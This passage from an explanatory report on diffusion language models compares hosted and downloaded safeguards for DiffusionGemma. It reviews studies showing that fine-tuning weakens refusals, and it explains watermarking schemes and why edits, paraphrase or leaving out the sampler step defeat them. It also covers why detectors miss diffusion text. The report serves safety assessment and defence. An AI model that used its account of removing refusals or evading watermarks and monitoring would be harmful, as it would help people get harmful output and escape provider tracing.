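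Inception's *Terms of Use* (2025) prohibit fraud, misinformation, political campaign content, spam and attacks on computer networks, among other uses. Inception may suspend an account for any reason and use customers' prompts to enforce its rules. The terms, the company's FAQ and its rate-limit page don't describe a content filter, refusal tests or account monitoring. Inception may have such safeguards, but customers can't judge them from these documents.

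Inception's prompt guide recommends that developers put essential rules last, because Mercury gives recent text a lot of weight. Inception doesn't offer fine-tuning through its public service, so ordinary customers can't retrain a Mercury model to refuse less.

Google used a waiting list to limit access to the hosted demonstration of Gemini Diffusion. Google says it ran the same safety evaluations on DiffusionGemma as on its proprietary Gemini models, but those tests did not cover any filters. Google also offers DiffusionGemma through its cloud platform, and other companies can host it. Someone assessing a hosted version should therefore ask the host which filters it has added.

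### What remains after DiffusionGemma is downloaded

| Control | Hosted service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Token limits, account monitoring and logs | The provider enforces them | None, unless the user adds them |
| Prompt and output filters | The provider runs them | Optional |
| Sampler limits, steering and watermarks | The provider sets them | The user can change or remove them |
| Refusal training | Remains, and the provider can improve it | Remains until the user trains it away |
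| Harmful material left out of the training data | Remains left out | Remains left out unless the user trains on it |

DiffusionGemma is easy to obtain and run. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification. A copy of its download page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, dated 25 August 2026, showed 1,952,156 downloads in a month. This overstates the number of users, since one person or automated system can download the model many times. The compressed version runs on a single high-end gaming graphics card. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag announced an official fine-tuning tutorial built on Hackable Diffusion, a Google software toolkit, and pointed developers to tools from Unsloth and Nvidia.

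At 700 tokens per second, a home graphics card handling one request at a time generates about 84 answers of 500 tokens a minute, fewer than the 200 that Inception's free tier allows. For someone with one card, avoiding filters and monitoring therefore probably matters more than avoiding rate limits.

Google DeepMind says it released DiffusionGemma's weights so that researchers could study the model's internal workings and developers could build products without restrictive licence terms. Companies had kept earlier fast models, such as Mercury and Gemini Diffusion, on their own servers, and Google DeepMind considered the existing open models either less capable or too slow. It also expected people with little computing power to make specialised versions. Within weeks of the release, developers had adapted the model for speech recognition and for drafting radiology reports.

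The research argument for releasing weights is strong, because ReFuse, A2D and most of the steering methods need internal states or weight changes, and researchers could develop them only because LLaDA and Dream were open. But the same access lets others remove safeguards, and Google can't withdraw copies that people already have. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

Google advises developers to add safeguards that suit their product and its users. In its model card, it refers them to its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit and recommends privacy-preserving techniques and continuous monitoring for bias. It adds that technical limitations and education can help reduce malicious use. This advice helps companies that want to deploy the model responsibly, but it won't stop someone who wants harmful answers.

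Filtering the training data gives some protection that remains after release. Google says it removed child sexual abuse material at several stages of data preparation, along with some personal and other sensitive information. A user can train the model further on the missing material but must first obtain it, whereas refusal training only makes the model less likely to use what it has already learned.

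### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Training a model for a new task can weaken its refusals even if the new examples are harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two 7-billion-parameter autoregressive models, on grade-school mathematics, film-review sentiment and code. Attack success rates rose after training on these harmless datasets, and further when the data included harmful examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews similar findings for other autoregressive models, including cases where people deliberately removed refusals with little data or expense.

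*Unforgotten Safety* treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. It tests methods from continual learning, a field that tries to prevent this loss.

No published study appears to have measured this effect on a diffusion language model, but indirect evidence suggests it would happen there too. Short training runs greatly changed how often LLaDA refused, and one of them, MOSA, took about 12 minutes on two chips. If so little training can strengthen refusals, a similar amount can probably weaken them. LLaDA's base model, which had no chat training, also answered 86 per cent of harmful requests in one test, compared with 1 per cent for the chat version. Most of the chat version's refusals therefore come from a late stage of training, whose effects further training can change.

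The conversion of Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma was itself a form of retraining, so it could already have weakened some refusals.

A developer who fine-tunes a diffusion model should run the same refusal tests before and after. On 400 harmful requests, a rise in harmful answers from 20 to 40 would be too large to attribute to chance. The developer could also mix examples of safe behaviour into the new training data. A2D's examples suit a masked model because they cover harmful text anywhere in the answer, although nobody seems to have tested whether they stop fine-tuning from weakening refusals. A separate guard model adds protection because fine-tuning doesn't change it, but a probe that reads the model's internal states needs retesting because fine-tuning can change those states.

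### Watermarking text written out of order

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a text that someone with a secret key can detect. It can help a provider trace spam or false articles back to its own service. *LR-DWM* (2026) describes the usual method for autoregressive models. At each position, the key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the sampler makes green tokens somewhat more likely. The detector later reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, the score for a text of T tokens is

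z = (number of green tokens − T ÷ 2) ÷ √(T ÷ 4)

A 200-token text with 130 green tokens scores 4.2. Text without the watermark would score that high about once in 90,000 times.

This method needs the preceding token, which a diffusion model may not have settled yet. That position may still be blank in a masked model, while in a uniform model it may hold a random token that is later replaced, so the sampler would use one green list and the detector another. When the sampler keeps two neighbouring tokens in the same step, it can't use either one to determine the other's list.

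*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the first study of the problem, uses the model's predictions for the missing previous token. Suppose the model gives "the" a 70 per cent chance and "a" a 30 per cent chance at that position, and "cat" is green only after "the". "Cat" then has a 70 per cent chance of being green, so the sampler can raise its probability in proportion. The method also favours tokens that make later ones more likely to be green, as *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains.

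*LR-DWM* instead uses whichever neighbours are already in place, on the left or the right.

1. Before filling a position, the program checks which of its two neighbours the sampler has already filled.
2. The secret key and each available neighbour select a green list.
3. The program makes tokens on those lists more likely, and the sampler chooses as usual.
4. The detector reads the finished text, where both neighbours are known, and checks whether more tokens match their green lists than chance would produce.

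In an invented example, the draft reads "the ___ slept", and the model gives "cat" a probability of 30 per cent, "dog" 40 per cent and "baby" 30 per cent. Each of the two green lists doubles the weight of the tokens on it. "Cat" is on both lists, "dog" is on one and "baby" is on neither, so the weights become 120, 80 and 30, and the probabilities become about 52, 35 and 13 per cent. "Cat" is now the most likely word, although the sentence makes sense with any of the three.

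Edits weaken this kind of watermark because they break up the pairs of neighbouring words it relies on. If someone replaces 10 per cent of the words at random, about 81 per cent of the pairs remain intact, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A paraphrase can change nearly all the pairs.

Using more context makes a watermark more fragile. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) presents a method in which each list depends on two other tokens. When 20 per cent of the tokens were replaced, its detection rate was 6.7 percentage points lower than that of an adapted version of the usual green-list method, because about 64 per cent of pairs of tokens remain intact but only 51 per cent of groups of three. The new method still separated watermarked from ordinary text well after every kind of token edit tested, with an AUROC above 0.96. Both methods detected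 watermarks less often in programs than in written answers, because code offers fewer choices between equally good tokens.

*dgMARK* (Hong and No, 2026) hides a watermark in the order in which a model fills its blanks. A secret function assigns each candidate token a 0 or a 1, and the sampler first fills positions where a strong candidate has the required value. It fills the other positions later, and their predictions may change as the surrounding text is filled in. The method doesn't alter the model's probabilities directly. The detector examines one stretch of text at a time to cope with edits.

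DiffusionGemma may be difficult to watermark because it accepts a token only when its probability is very high. Suppose a red token has a probability of 99.9 per cent and a green token, which the watermark favours, has 0.1 per cent. Multiplying the green token's weight by seven raises its probability only to about 0.7 per cent. The watermark would have to influence earlier steps, when more words are still possible, but the model might later undo the change.

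Short messages are also hard to identify one at a time. If 65 per cent of the tokens are green, a 50-token message scores about 2.1, which ordinary text exceeds almost 2 per cent of the time. Twenty such messages from the same account contain 1,000 tokens and together score about 9.5. A social network working with the provider could trace an account's posts more reliably by testing them together than by testing a single post. However, the sampler adds all these watermarks, so someone running a downloaded copy can leave them out.

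### Detecting diffusion text without a watermark

General detectors of AI-written text may often miss text from diffusion models. Many of them use perplexity, which is low when another model can easily predict the text, and burstiness, which measures how much the writing varies. In preliminary experiments, *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) found that detectors designed for autoregressive text missed far more of LLaDA's output than of autoregressive text. The study's explanation is that diffusion text often resembles human writing on these two measures.

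LLaDA is an early model, and some of its unpredictability may come from clumsy wording. DiffusionGemma began as an autoregressive model, and its text could be easier or harder to detect. The detection failures also may not be specific to diffusion. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* that detectors often fail on text from unfamiliar models, and even after simple style changes.

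A platform that wants to detect text from diffusion models should test its detector on recent models at several sampler settings, and on human writing from its own users. Even a detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of a million human posts, so a positive result can justify a closer look at an account but not a suspension.
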